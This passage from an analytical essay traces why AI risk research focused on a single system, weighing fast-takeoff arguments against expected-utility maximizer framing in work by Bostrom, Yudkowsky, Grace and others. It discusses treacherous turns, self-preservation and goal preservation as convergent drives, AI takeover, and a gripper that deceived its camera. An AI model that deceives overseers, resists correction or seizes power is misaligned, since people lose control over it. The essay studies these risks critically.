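Takeoff is only part of the explanation. Near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky complained that Hanson treated minds as black boxes that you can only make cheaper and more numerous. Yudkowsky preferred to look inside the box, and admitted that he didn't spend much time thinking about more than one box at a time. Given more hardware, he would think about how to build a bigger brain. He thought size and number were very different, since a chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees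 can't do what one human can. Solomonoff had also come to favor large machines over many small ones. That preference comes from beliefs about how thinking scales up, which have little to do with expected utility.

Yudkowsky also wanted some kind of unified world order for moral reasons. He thought that if many agents could attack each other, they would waste enormous resources on defense, and that nobody could stop the worst of them from torturing minds in private. A world government would meet this need just as well as a dominant AI would.

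Yudkowsky was afraid of AIs even if the takeoff wasn't local. He thought a large population of AIs could easily cooperate to cut humans out of their legal systems, since people would be slow, defenseless and unproductive. Hanson replied that the AIs would need those same legal systems to keep the peace among themselves, so attacking human property would be risky for them too. Both were reasoning about many rational agents, so even Yudkowsky could use the maximizer framing without having a single system in mind.

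### Which premise comes first

In the next few years, people at the Singularity Institute combined the two beliefs in short introductions to AI risk, though in different orders. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) cite Omohundro for the claim that many AIs will tend to maximize some goal. They argue separately that an intelligence explosion could be sudden, for three reasons that don't refer to AIs' goals: software is probably the bottleneck, there may be plenty of spare hardware when the software arrives, and humans may be the least intelligent species capable of building a technological civilization.

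They also suggest a second way for AIs to become maximizers. If AIs evolve under competition, selection will favor those that put reproduction above everything else, including support for humans. This requires a population of competitors, but no machine has to edit itself.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon came closer to a derivation in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They first ask whether people will build human-level AI, then list the advantages such a machine would have over us, including more hardware, faster communication, the ability to copy itself and greater rationality. On rationality, they note that AI designers often use expected utility as their model of a rational agent, and that a machine built on that model could follow through on plans better than people do. Next they argue, following Omohundro and Bostrom, that nearly any advanced AI will want to improve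 its own intelligence. They discuss the explosion only after this, and say that this instrumental goal may drive the feedback loop.

Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument for an intelligence explosion does use the self-improvement drive as a premise. But the argument would also work if programmers ordered the AI to improve itself, or if the AI were any goal-seeking system rather than a maximizer. It doesn't require a single machine either, since they imagine a large population of AIs improving themselves in rapid succession.

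Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, start with an intelligence explosion, citing Good and others. They then say that if we can't stop a self-improving AI from reaching its goals, we should give it good ones, and most of the chapter is about how hard that would be. They illustrate this with a "Golem Genie" that returns in fifty years to enforce throughout the universe whatever moral theory you give it. If you tell it to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience forever.

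In a footnote, they say that they discuss one AI "for simplicity". They acknowledge that several AIs might go through an explosion at about the same time and compete for years or decades, with even less predictable results, but say they don't have space to discuss this. So they didn't infer the single AI from either belief. They don't explain in the footnote why one AI seemed like the simple case. It would seem natural to a writer who expects a fast local takeoff, or to one used to thinking about a single decision-maker.

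The simplification also affects their argument. The genie can remake the universe because nobody can oppose it. If there were several rival genies, a mistake in one genie's moral theory would ruin everything only if that genie won. But each rival's designers would still face the difficulty of writing down human values.

Another footnote connects the beliefs more closely. Muehlhauser and Helm say they have in mind an AI whose utility function assigns values to states of the world, not today's reinforcement learning agents, which only try to maximize expected reward. They think a reinforcement learning agent might tamper with its own reward signal, and might never become superintelligent because it has no model of itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware. They therefore choose the kind of maximizer partly by asking which kind could become superintelligent. This reasoning leads from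 self-improvement to a maximizer without requiring all machines to converge to rationality, because any that don't become maximizers of this kind wouldn't improve enough to worry about.

Their argument also depends partly on their definitions. They define machine intelligence in terms of "optimal goal fulfillment" in many environments and rename superintelligence "machine superoptimizer", so every intelligence explosion ends in a powerful optimizer by definition. This leaves out very capable systems with no stable goals of their own, and they give no argument that such systems are impossible.

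### Bostrom's convergent means

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom defended two theses about the goals of intelligent machines. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The other thesis is instrumental convergence, and his list of convergent means has five entries:

- self-preservation
- keeping one's present final goals
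- cognitive enhancement
- better technology
- more resources

Bostrom, like Omohundro in 2008, needs to assume only that an agent has goals to include cognitive enhancement on his list of instrumental values. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and an agent can have that skill without a complete utility function.

He was more cautious than Omohundro about coherence. An agent with inconsistent beliefs has little to lose if it never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or if it refuses to bet. An agent that can get good advice from others might also see little need to gain knowledge itself. The enhancements an agent wants therefore depend on its goals and situation.

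Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, describes a situation in which an AI would have a very strong motive to improve itself. The AI has goals that more and more resources would serve, and it has a chance of becoming the first superintelligence and gaining control of the future. It would then have reason to sacrifice almost anything to get smarter before anyone else. This reverses the usual order of the argument, because the prospect of a fast takeoff in which the winner gains so much gives the AI its reason to improve itself. If progress were slow and shared, an AI with the same goals would have a weaker reason to do so.

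### A growth equation with no goals in it

When Bostrom discusses the speed of takeoff in *Superintelligence*, he doesn't rely on convergent goals. He writes

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence. $O$ is "optimization power", the amount of design effort going into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. $R$ is "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. Effort can come from the system, the project that runs it and the rest of the world. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point after which most of the effort comes from the system.

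The possible results vary a great deal. Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 1, an effort of 1 and a recalcitrance of 1, and time is in years. (These numbers, and the formulas for recalcitrance, are only for illustration.)

With constant effort from outside and constant recalcitrance, intelligence rises by 1 each year. After ten years it is 11.

If effort instead equals the system's own intelligence, then $dI/dt = I$ and growth is exponential. After ten years, intelligence is about 22,000.

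The system may get harder to improve as it gets smarter. If recalcitrance also equals intelligence, the two cancel, and intelligence again rises by 1 a year, as it did with a constant human team, even though the system now does all the research on itself. If recalcitrance equals the square of intelligence, progress is slower still.

| Effort | Recalcitrance | Intelligence after 5 years | After 10 years |
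|---|---|---|---|
| constant | constant | 6 | 11 |
| equal to $I$ | constant | 148 | 22,026 |
| equal to $I$ | $\sqrt{I}$ | 12.3 | 36 |
| equal to $I$ | $I$ | 6 | 11 |
| equal to $I$ | $I^2$ | 3.3 | 4.6 |

The lower rows count against Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement should either stall or explode. Growth is steady but slower than exponential if recalcitrance follows any fixed positive power of $I$, so the result doesn't depend on one exact formula. Yudkowsky could reply that real research has jumps and thresholds that smooth formulas leave out, and that steady growth could still be very fast by human standards if the first doubling took an hour.

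Bostrom gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level, meaning that a system would be easy to improve further at that point. For example, there might be spare hardware to run it on, or it might suddenly become able to read and absorb what people have written. These are empirical claims about AI development that don't depend on a machine's preferences.

Goals affect the equation only through the share of its ability that a system puts into improving itself. If that share is $m$, its effort is $mI$, and with constant recalcitrance its intelligence doubles every $0.69/m$ years. A system that puts all its ability into self-improvement doubles its intelligence in about eight months, and one that puts in a tenth takes about seven years. A self-improvement drive would raise $m$, but an employer can also set $m$. The equation also doesn't specify where the intelligence is located, since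 $I$ could stand for the ability of one machine or of a whole industry.

### From a lead to control of the world

To judge whether one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the leading project's lead over the next one. In past races to develop important technologies, that lead was usually a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. If takeoff takes days, the leader will probably finish before anyone else has begun. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it takes months, either could happen.

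The faster two projects grow, the larger the gap that a given lead produces. Suppose both grow exponentially at the same rate, and one is six months ahead. If ability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times. The calculation assumes that the second project learns nothing from the first. Hanson would object to this assumption, since he had listed leaks, shared standards and competitors' need for inputs from one another among the things that narrow such gaps.

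An actor with a decisive advantage may choose not to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and didn't try to take over the world. Bostrom suggests that a human organization might hold back because it gains little from additional resources, avoids risks, respects moral limits, is unsure of its position or struggles to keep its members together. He thinks an AI could be free of many of these restraints, partly because it might actually maximize expected utility. This is the clearest place in the book where the maximizer framing supports the prediction of a single dominant system.

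The prediction of a takeover depends both on the AI maximizing expected utility and on its goals being able to use almost unlimited resources. For example, an AI might control 100 units of resources and have the chance to gamble them all on a 51% chance of getting 200. If its utility is proportional to its resources, the gamble scores 102 and keeping what it has scores 100, so it accepts. If its utility is the square root of its resources, the gamble scores about 7.2 and keeping what it has scores 10, so it refuses, even though it is still a perfect expected utility maximizer.

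Bostrom combines these ideas when he asks whether the default outcome is doom. The first superintelligence may gain a decisive advantage, its goals may have nothing to do with human welfare (the orthogonality thesis), and it may want the resources people need to survive (instrumental convergence). In this argument, takeoff gives the superintelligence its power, and its goals make that power dangerous. Bostrom argued for fast takeoff three chapters before he introduced instrumental convergence, and he did not use either to prove the other.

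One of the book's fifteen chapters is about worlds with many powerful AIs. Bostrom expects that machine workers, which can be copied cheaply, would drive wages down to the cost of running a machine, too little for a human to live on. He compares human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s. Owners of capital could become very rich, while the machines might work constantly for bare subsistence. This discussion draws heavily on Hanson's economics.

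He also thinks such a world might not last. One AI could later pull ahead, or the AIs could merge or form a common government by treaty. The chapter shows that Bostrom could apply ideas about rational agents to many agents at once, and that doing so raised different problems, such as wages, property and population. Later critics have written a lot about how little of the book's advice is for that kind of world.

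### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky returned to the debate in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he tried to turn it into a question that others could research. He asked what the returns on cognitive reinvestment are, meaning how much extra mental work a mind gets back when it puts its work into building larger, faster or better-designed minds.

Yudkowsky looked to evolution for part of the answer, as he had in 2008. Human brains are about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. Natural selection produced them from the brains of earlier hominids in a few million years, and each new step didn't take ten times as long as the last. He inferred that better brains did not become drastically harder to find, at least up to the human level. Because natural selection works without insight, he thought an intelligent designer should do better.

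It is hard to know how much this tells us about AI. Selection never became better at selecting when brains improved, so the record can't show what happens when improvements feed back. The record also stops at humans. Yudkowsky replied that nothing is special about the human level and that human thinking has many visible flaws to correct. Hanson had already answered that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't mean you know how to build a car.

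Yudkowsky's 2013 argument for an intelligence explosion uses evolution as evidence about the returns on building better minds, even though natural selection has no goals. Like Good's 1965 argument, it does not require an expected utility maximizer.

### A self-modifying agent as a mathematical problem

Yudkowsky needed a theory of goals for a different reason. He thought a friendly AI would have to change itself a billion times without its values shifting. If each change had a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting those values, they would have only about a 37% chance of surviving all the changes. To raise that to 99%, the chance of corruption would have to be about one in a hundred billion per change. Testing can't provide that much confidence, so he looked for proofs.

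In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed how an AI could keep its goals while modifying itself as a research project. They argued that an AI will usually want to keep its goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. But to succeed, the AI also has to predict correctly what each change will do. They named Schmidhuber's Gödel machine as an existing toy model.

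In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff treated self-modification as a case of one agent building another that shares its goals. An agent "tiles" if it will approve a successor much like itself, which will approve another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Imagine an agent that controls the gates of a dam, and that opens a gate only if it can prove the town below will stay dry. It wants to build a faster successor with the same rule. It can't check all the successor's decisions in advance, because it doesn't know what situations will come up, and if it could work through them all it would hardly need a successor. So it tries to reason in general terms:

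1. The successor will open a gate only if it has proved that the town will stay dry.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. The town will therefore stay dry.

Step 2 is the problem, because the successor uses the same rules of proof as the agent, so the agent is trying to prove that its own proofs are always right. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. If a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this system can prove the statement, the statement is true", then it can already prove the statement. An agent that could prove step 2 for every statement could therefore prove *every* statement, including that the town will stay dry with all the gates open, which would make its proofs worthless.

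The agent can avoid this by giving its successor weaker rules of proof, which it can prove sound using its own stronger rules. But each successor must then weaken the rules again. An agent that started with a hundred levels of strength could approve only about a hundred generations, and Yudkowsky wanted a billion changes. Keeping a Gödel machine's proof searcher after a rewrite raises a similar difficulty, because the machine has to rely on what the searcher will prove later.

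The obstacle applies to agents that require proof. People rely on their own future reasoning without proving that it is sound, and an AI that learned from evidence could presumably do the same. But it would then have no guarantee, and Yudkowsky wanted one because he expected an AI to rewrite itself so many times in succession. His expectation of an intelligence explosion therefore determined what he required of a theory of goals in this work. Omohundro had predicted that self-improving machines would become maximizers, while Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were trying to find out how a self-improving machine could keep its goals at all.

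They found technical ways to keep the chain of successors going, but thought they had only partly solved the underlying puzzle. Their basic agent acts once it has proved that an action achieves its goal, without looking for the best action, so it isn't an expected utility maximizer. They offered only a very crude version for agents that weigh probabilities and utilities, and left open what rule such an agent should use when it rewrites itself.

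## 2018 to 2022: which belief led the field to study a single system

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought both beliefs to a much larger audience, and by the end of the decade people working on AI risk were critically examining its argument. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identifies three features of that argument: AI is dangerous because its goals may not match ours (the alignment problem), one AI system's abilities will jump suddenly instead of growing gradually, and a catastrophe that destroys humanity or its long-term future is therefore likely.

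Adamczewski considers the jump crucial to three of the book's claims:

- One AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Without a jump, it would have rivals of nearly the same ability.
- People can't solve the alignment problem by trial and error. Without a jump, they could learn from the failures of weaker systems.
- An AI is likely to make a "treacherous turn", cooperating while it is weak and attacking once it can win. Without a jump, people would probably catch some less capable AI trying this and failing.

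The last two also help explain why so much early work was theoretical. If people get only one attempt, it makes sense to work out what goals a single machine will have before anyone builds it.

Adamczewski summarizes what depends on the jump without arguing that it won't happen. "Crucial" is slightly too strong for the first claim, because smooth growth can also produce a decisive lead if it is fast compared with the gap between projects.

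He also describes a newer argument, from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and from Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, that keeps the alignment problem but doesn't assume the jump. In this argument, AI systems spread gradually through the economy, and if nobody has solved the alignment problem by then, human values slowly lose their influence. A commenter on Adamczewski's summary pointed out that a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the best AI and the next best, while the gradual version depends on the gap between AIs and people. Many AIs could together surpass people without any one of them dominating the others. Someone can therefore stop expecting a single dominant system and still worry about AI systems' goals.

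### The brain in a box

Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the jump itself into two. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview, he describes the older argument roughly like this:

1. For a long time AI systems stay narrow and don't change the world much. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, someone has a single system about as smart as a person in most respects.
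2. A radically more intelligent system follows soon afterwards, because people run the first one on more hardware or let it work on its own code.
3. The superintelligent system pursues a goal, and most goals that people might give it turn out to be harmful.

Garfinkel calls the first step the "brain in a box" scenario, a phrase he takes from Yudkowsky. His first objection is to this step. He thinks writers argued for the second step at length but often treated the first as background.

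The first step describes a world in which only one AI is important, before that system has improved itself and before anyone has said what its goals are. A writer who starts there can focus on a single system without assuming an intelligence explosion or a maximizer.

The alternative Garfinkel described to Lempel and colleagues is a smooth expansion, in which AI systems can do more of the tasks that people do each year and individual systems become more general. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it is already much better than people at most of it, and many other very capable systems exist alongside it.

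Lempel asked whether narrow systems good at programming AI could set off the explosion anyway. Garfinkel replied that "do science" isn't a single task. Designing and making better chips takes many different tasks, and if AI takes over some of them every year, research doesn't switch from human to automated in any single year.

That makes a sudden start less likely, but steady automation can still end in a surge. Suppose automated tasks take no time and people do the rest at their usual speed. Automating half the work then makes research twice as fast, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. If AI takes over ten percentage points of the work every year, research speed only doubles in the first five years, and nearly all of the speedup comes in the last few. But if competitors are automating at about the same rate, the surge happens across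 the industry.

Garfinkel said that an argument from human evolution might persuade him to expect a sudden jump. The argument is that humans can go to the moon and chimpanzees can't, even though few generations and probably few mutations separate humans from ancestors who achieved very little. He wanted someone to show that AI development is similar enough to human evolution for the comparison to hold. In 2013, Yudkowsky had used evolution mostly as evidence about the returns on better brains, which belongs to the second step.

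Garfinkel also doubts the third step, or at least the way people argue for it. That most *possible* goals are harmful doesn't mean that the goals people build will be. He points out that most possible airplanes have at least one window open. Ten windows can be open or closed in 1,024 combinations, and 1,023 of those include an open window, but nobody predicts that airlines will fly that way. Designers choose among the possibilities, so what matters is what the design process favors. This is a good reply to an argument from counting, but it assumes that designers can inspect a system's goals about as easily as they can see a window. The theorists who worried about treacherous turns thought designers couldn't.

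Gradual progress would help here too, because people would see minor deceptions first. Garfinkel mentioned a simulated robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it seemed to be handling the object when it wasn't.

Garfinkel offered Lempel and colleagues a second alternative from his colleague Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). As Garfinkel understands it, Drexler thinks people overestimate how large a role very general systems will play. Most AI systems today are specialized. It is often easier to build two systems that each do one task than one system that does both well, and organisms and economies tend to specialize more as they grow. People who worry that general systems will cause havoc would also have a reason to build narrow ones. Garfinkel wasn't sure which alternative was more likely, and thought a mixture that is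 hard to describe might be the most likely outcome.

### Coherence without goals

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, separately challenged the maximizer belief, arguing that coherence arguments do not show that advanced AI will be goal-directed. He used "goal-directed" in roughly its ordinary sense, to describe a system that behaves similarly in different situations, gathers resources, and doesn't just act aimlessly. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) reconstructs his reasoning before replying to it.

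Imagine a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. We can write down a utility function that it maximizes perfectly:

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the creature does in fact make movement } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is everything that has happened so far. The creature scores 1 every time, so it is an expected utility maximizer. Coherence arguments don't restrict what an agent may care about, so they give no grounds for faulting it. We can construct a utility function like this for any behavior, so we can't predict how something will behave, or conclude that it is dangerous, just from learning that it maximizes expected utility.

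Armstrong and his coauthors had made the same observation about Omohundro in 2014. Shah's argument undermines the inference from "a superintelligent machine will be coherent" to "it will have goals that it pursues across the world". Someone who feared advanced AI only because of that inference would need another reason, such as the expectation that people will build goal-directed systems because they are useful. The argument leaves Omohundro's reasoning intact, because he starts with a system that has goals and ends with a maximizer.

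It also limits how much the maximizer framing could have contributed to the focus on a single system. A superintelligent AI that only twitched would threaten no one, and nobody would organize a research field around it. The focus on one powerful AI must have depended partly on an assumption that the AI would have goals about the outside world, which doesn't follow from the mathematics of expected utility.

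Critics mostly accepted the logic of Shah's argument. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls it technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) agrees that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

Grace tried to spell out the connection. She says that coherence arguments don't rule out any behavior but can still make some behaviors more likely. The twitching creature doesn't become coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function for it. It may have real preferences that its twitching doesn't serve, and if it can notice this and change its behavior, it will.

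In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 for a membership with no usable morning classes, when the ordinary one cost $5. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, but if it wants the user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two inconsistently from one choice to the next, then it has a reason to change, and so do the people who built it.

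Grace describes three ways this pressure could act: an agent might fix its own preferences, the designers or the training process might fix them, or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones. She expects a corrected agent to resemble the original with less internal conflict. If an agent treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls, it will more likely settle on about twelve than develop a desire to ride a dolphin. It then stops wasting effort on trades that undo each other, so it pursues what it already wanted more forcefully.

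She doesn't claim that the pressure is strong. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, yet when offered the pair of gambles in the Allais paradox, they still make choices that don't fit any utility function. Computers have sometimes managed in decades what took evolution far longer, so the human record isn't enough to determine how strong the pressure is for AI.

### Goals without maximizing

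In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) considers systems that pursue goals without being maximizers. She thinks every real system that pursues goals is like this, because calculating the best action for a utility function is intractable. She calls such systems pseudo-agents and places them on a rough spectrum. A thermostat is at one end, a thermostat that also controls the windows is further along, and near the far end is a system that funds research, influences your culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep your room at 68 degrees.

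Systems near the thermostat end can still be very useful. Grace imagines a machine that reliably tidies a house using a huge number of "if X, then Y" reflexes. It wouldn't look for strange new ways to get houses tidy, and it wouldn't tend to become more coherent unless one of its reflexes happened to make it reconsider its own design.

The argument for dangerous AI relies on the claim that a maximizer with an ambitious goal takes *every* opportunity that scores well, including seizing resources from people. A pseudo-agent may tend to bring something about but still pass up most opportunities to do so. Grace describes a world full of AI systems that trade stocks, direct traffic or try to make Walmart profitable, and never consider taking over anything because they weren't built for that kind of behavior. She thinks companies might prefer to buy these systems if maximizers cause trouble whenever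 their goals are slightly wrong.

She also qualified her 2021 argument, saying that an incoherent system that corrects itself might not get closer to coherence. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. Bananas, oranges and pears are now all equal, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences remain circular. She guesses that corrections like this are rarer than ones that help, but she doesn't know.

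Grace treats the intelligence explosion as a separate and optional part of the case for AI risk. In her outline, superhuman AI could destroy humanity quickly, possibly after an explosion, or gain control gradually by accumulating resources. Her reasons for doubting an explosion don't involve goals. For example, technology already helps to improve technology, and a feedback loop can be slow. Someone could accept her doubts about the explosion and reject her doubts about goals, or the reverse.

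### Removing one belief at a time

If the two beliefs are rival explanations for the focus on a single system, we can drop each in turn and see whether the focus remains. Several of the texts already do this.

| Case | Fast local takeoff | Maximizers | What the author ends up discussing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's view in 2008 | yes | yes | one AI and its goals |
| Omohundro's many agents | not assumed | yes | property rights, defense and trade |
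| Bostrom's multipolar chapter | no | yes | wages, population and treaties |
| Good | an explosion, but not tied to one system | no | people instructing machines, and who controls them |
| Drexler, as Garfinkel describes him | no | no | many specialized systems |
| Hanson's imaginary tool company | yes | no | one company and its lead |

Omohundro and Bostrom show that if AI systems are still maximizers but no single project races ahead, the analysis has to include other AI systems and human institutions. People still have to choose each system's goals well, which Omohundro considered critical, but the future no longer depends on one such choice.

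Good and Drexler describe AI systems that speed up AI research without a unified maximizer. Garfinkel credits Drexler with the point that intermediate systems could help design other systems and keep them safe. Neither Good nor Drexler treats one machine's goals as the whole problem. Good did want a single machine eventually, but as a way to stop separate machines from fighting.

Neither Good nor Drexler framed AI as a maximizer or expected a fast *local* takeoff, so their work can't show whether removing the maximizer alone would remove the focus on a single system. Hanson's imaginary company, which secretly improves its tools until it can take over the world, is the case that removes only the maximizer, because its tools don't need to want anything. An observer would still have good reason to concentrate on this one company, but would ask who owns it, what the owners intend and whether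 anyone can stop them.

The two beliefs mostly explain different parts of the habit. The expectation of a fast local takeoff explains why people studied *one* project, and the expectation that AI will pursue goals of its own explains why they studied the machine's goals more than its owners. The second explanation doesn't require a full maximizer. An AI with somewhat inconsistent goals and a decisive lead could also ruin the future, and anyone who expected one would want to know what it was trying to do.

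These cases test what the arguments require, but they don't show what the authors would have worked on if they had changed their minds. Bostrom, for instance, wrote his chapter on many AIs as one possibility among several, in a book that took fast takeoff very seriously.

### When many systems count as one

The test also requires knowing how to count AI systems, and the maximizer framing affects the count. Hoffman's *Paths to singleton*, a framework that readers were discussing by May 2016, examines how an AI takeoff might end in a "singleton", meaning one superintelligent agent that controls everything. One of its background assumptions is that agents with the same utility function will coordinate so well that we can treat them as a single agent.

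Suppose a company rents out a million copies of one AI, and every firm and government uses some of them. If all the copies want the same outcome for the world, they have no reason to check one another, and on Hoffman's assumption they count as one agent, even though power is widely distributed by the usual standards. A slow and widely shared takeoff would then still leave us with a single system to worry about. The many agents that Omohundro and Bostrom describe avoid this only because they want different things.

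The same reasoning applies to successors. An AI that rewrites itself a billion times is a series of a billion programs, which may have very little code in common. Someone who thinks in terms of utility functions can call them all one agent because each passes on the same goals to the next, which is what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried to guarantee with their tiling agents. If the goals changed, a later program could be a rival to an earlier one. Even the description of a takeoff as happening "in one system" may therefore depend on the maximizer framing.

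That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to separate the beliefs completely, but it has limits. Hanson's company has one owner and one set of secrets, so it remains one project whatever goals its tools have. Ownership can therefore make a takeoff local even if the tools share no goals.

Sharing a utility function also has to mean wanting the same outcomes, and running the same code doesn't guarantee that. Suppose two copies of a paperclip machine have 100 units of steel between them, and the first makes 2 clips per unit while the second has a better factory and makes 3. If both want as many paperclips as possible in the world, they will give all the steel to the second machine and make 300. If each wants paperclips in *its own* warehouse, the first will fight for the steel even though both run the same code, since it gets 200 clips by keeping it all and none by giving it away. Hutter's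 AIXI is like the machines that want clips in their own warehouses, because it maximizes its own reward, so two copies of AIXI could be in conflict.

Copies of a pseudo-agent are even harder to combine into a single agent, because they have no consistent ranking of outcomes to agree on. A million copies of a tidying robot would behave alike in similar situations, but they would not together form one agent with a plan for the world.

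Hoffman lists the assumption about shared utility functions among those he adopts to keep the framework manageable, and says he won't justify them there. Another, stronger assumption is that any intelligence that doesn't act as if it had a meaningful utility function is either irrelevant or a resource that some agent with a utility function can control. If we accept this, Drexler's specialized systems can never be the main actors. The framework is good evidence of how the two beliefs merge for someone who already holds both, but it does little to show that they must merge.

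Some of its other routes to a singleton don't need a sudden jump either. A leading project that keeps its discoveries private might stop trying to make money and use all its AI to improve itself. If each improvement makes the next one easier, the project could get far ahead of the others even if progress had been smooth until then. Leaks, diminishing returns and the temptation to rent out the AI make this less likely. AI systems with different utility functions might also agree to adopt a compromise utility function instead of fighting, which would turn them into a single agent.

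Owen Cotton-Barratt asked in a comment whether a world that acts as one because its members cooperate should count as a singleton. Hoffman conceded the line between such a world and one with many agents was blurry. If it is, "single-system focus" is also a blurry category, and a researcher who studies one agent with one utility function may think the result applies to a civilization of cooperating AIs.

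### Intelligence as the property of one mind

A third explanation doesn't depend on either belief. Grace notes that introductions to AI risk often start with the argument that humans dominate other species because humans are more intelligent, so something more intelligent will dominate humans. This comparison makes it easy to picture one AI mind against one human mind.

She thinks it gets the source of human power wrong. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the world. The difference comes from discoveries that people have shared and accumulated, and from much better ways of working together. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. So we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to outdo a hundred thousand people.

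Grace doesn't think this makes AI safe, because AI systems may well be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating. But if power comes mainly from taking part in a society, researchers should look at how many AI systems there are, how they cooperate, who owns them and what rights people give them. A researcher who believed that power comes from individual intelligence would tend to look at the single smartest system, and would also find it easy to believe that such a system could redesign itself without help.

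### What moved researchers

The evidence about why people chose to study single systems is thin. The most useful evidence is Yudkowsky's 2008 statement that he would change his plans if he stopped expecting a fast takeoff. He was influential, but he was only one person.

Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments had heavily influenced many of the people who went into AI safety and governance. *Superintelligence* first drew Garfinkel to the field. This shows that the older argument influenced people, but not which part of it did, since the book contains both beliefs and a reader could be persuaded by the combination.

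The researcher Jessica Taylor gave a more specific account in a comment on *Paths to singleton*. She thought a method for making many superintelligent AIs cooperate with people could be adapted to make one AI act for people. Conversely, if you could make one AI act for a person, you could give one to every person or group, and the AIs would cooperate. On this view, it is reasonable to study one system even if you expect many, because the solution carries over. For her research, the main difference between the two cases was how efficient a solution had to be, since only a group with a large lead over its competitors could use a slow and clumsy method.

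Hoffman found this plausible but not overwhelmingly likely. He compared AI systems to corporations, whose bad effects are much worse when there is a monopoly. He imagined a few large AIs that rent out weaker assistants, where each large AI behaves well only because the others' assistants are watching it. That arrangement requires several AIs, so no one could learn from it how to build one that is safe by itself.

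Taylor's comment shows that a researcher could focus on a single system as a simplification, much as Muehlhauser and Helm said they discussed one AI "for simplicity". That doesn't strictly require either belief. But the simplification seems more natural to someone who already thinks there may be only one system, so her explanation doesn't rule out that expectations about takeoff influenced the choice.

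Readers of Adamczewski's summary gave several other motives. One said they were moved most by the argument that AI will have a large impact and it is worth trying to make that impact good. Another noted that one early concern on LessWrong, how an AI can keep its values and trust itself while it changes itself, has nothing to do with sudden growth. This seems logically right, because a machine that rewrote itself once a year would face the same difficulty as one that did it every second, although the slower machine would give people time to check each change.

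A third reader thought that many people who worry about a sudden jump consider it less than 50% likely. They may still be acting reasonably. Suppose that research on a single dominant AI lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points if there is a jump and by 0.5 if there isn't, while research on many AIs and institutions lowers it by 1 point either way. Someone who gives a jump a 20% chance expects 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 points from research on a single AI, and should choose it. At a 5% chance, they expect only about 0.7 points, and should choose the other kind. The possibility of a jump can therefore explain a person's choice of work even if they think a jump is unlikely, and asking researchers whether they *expect* a fast takeoff would miss this.

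Adamczewski wanted people in the field to say which arguments were crucial to them, partly to avoid misunderstandings with outsiders. To tell the two beliefs apart, they would also need to say what they would work on if they dropped one and kept the other.

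## 2023 to 2026: evidence from AI systems that help build their successors

Omohundro had warned that modifying itself is risky for an AI, but he expected the risk to make AIs careful, not to stop them. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, went further in a paper first posted in May 2023. He argued that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because a smarter AI threatens the AI that creates it in the same way that it threatens people.

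In his main example, a machine is rewarded for making paperclips but learns to value bending metal into paperclip shapes, since the two always went together in training. It then trains a more capable successor on the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips in molds is more efficient, and learns to value casting. It makes more paperclips, so it scores higher on the reward, but the first machine values bending and now has a powerful rival for the world's metal.

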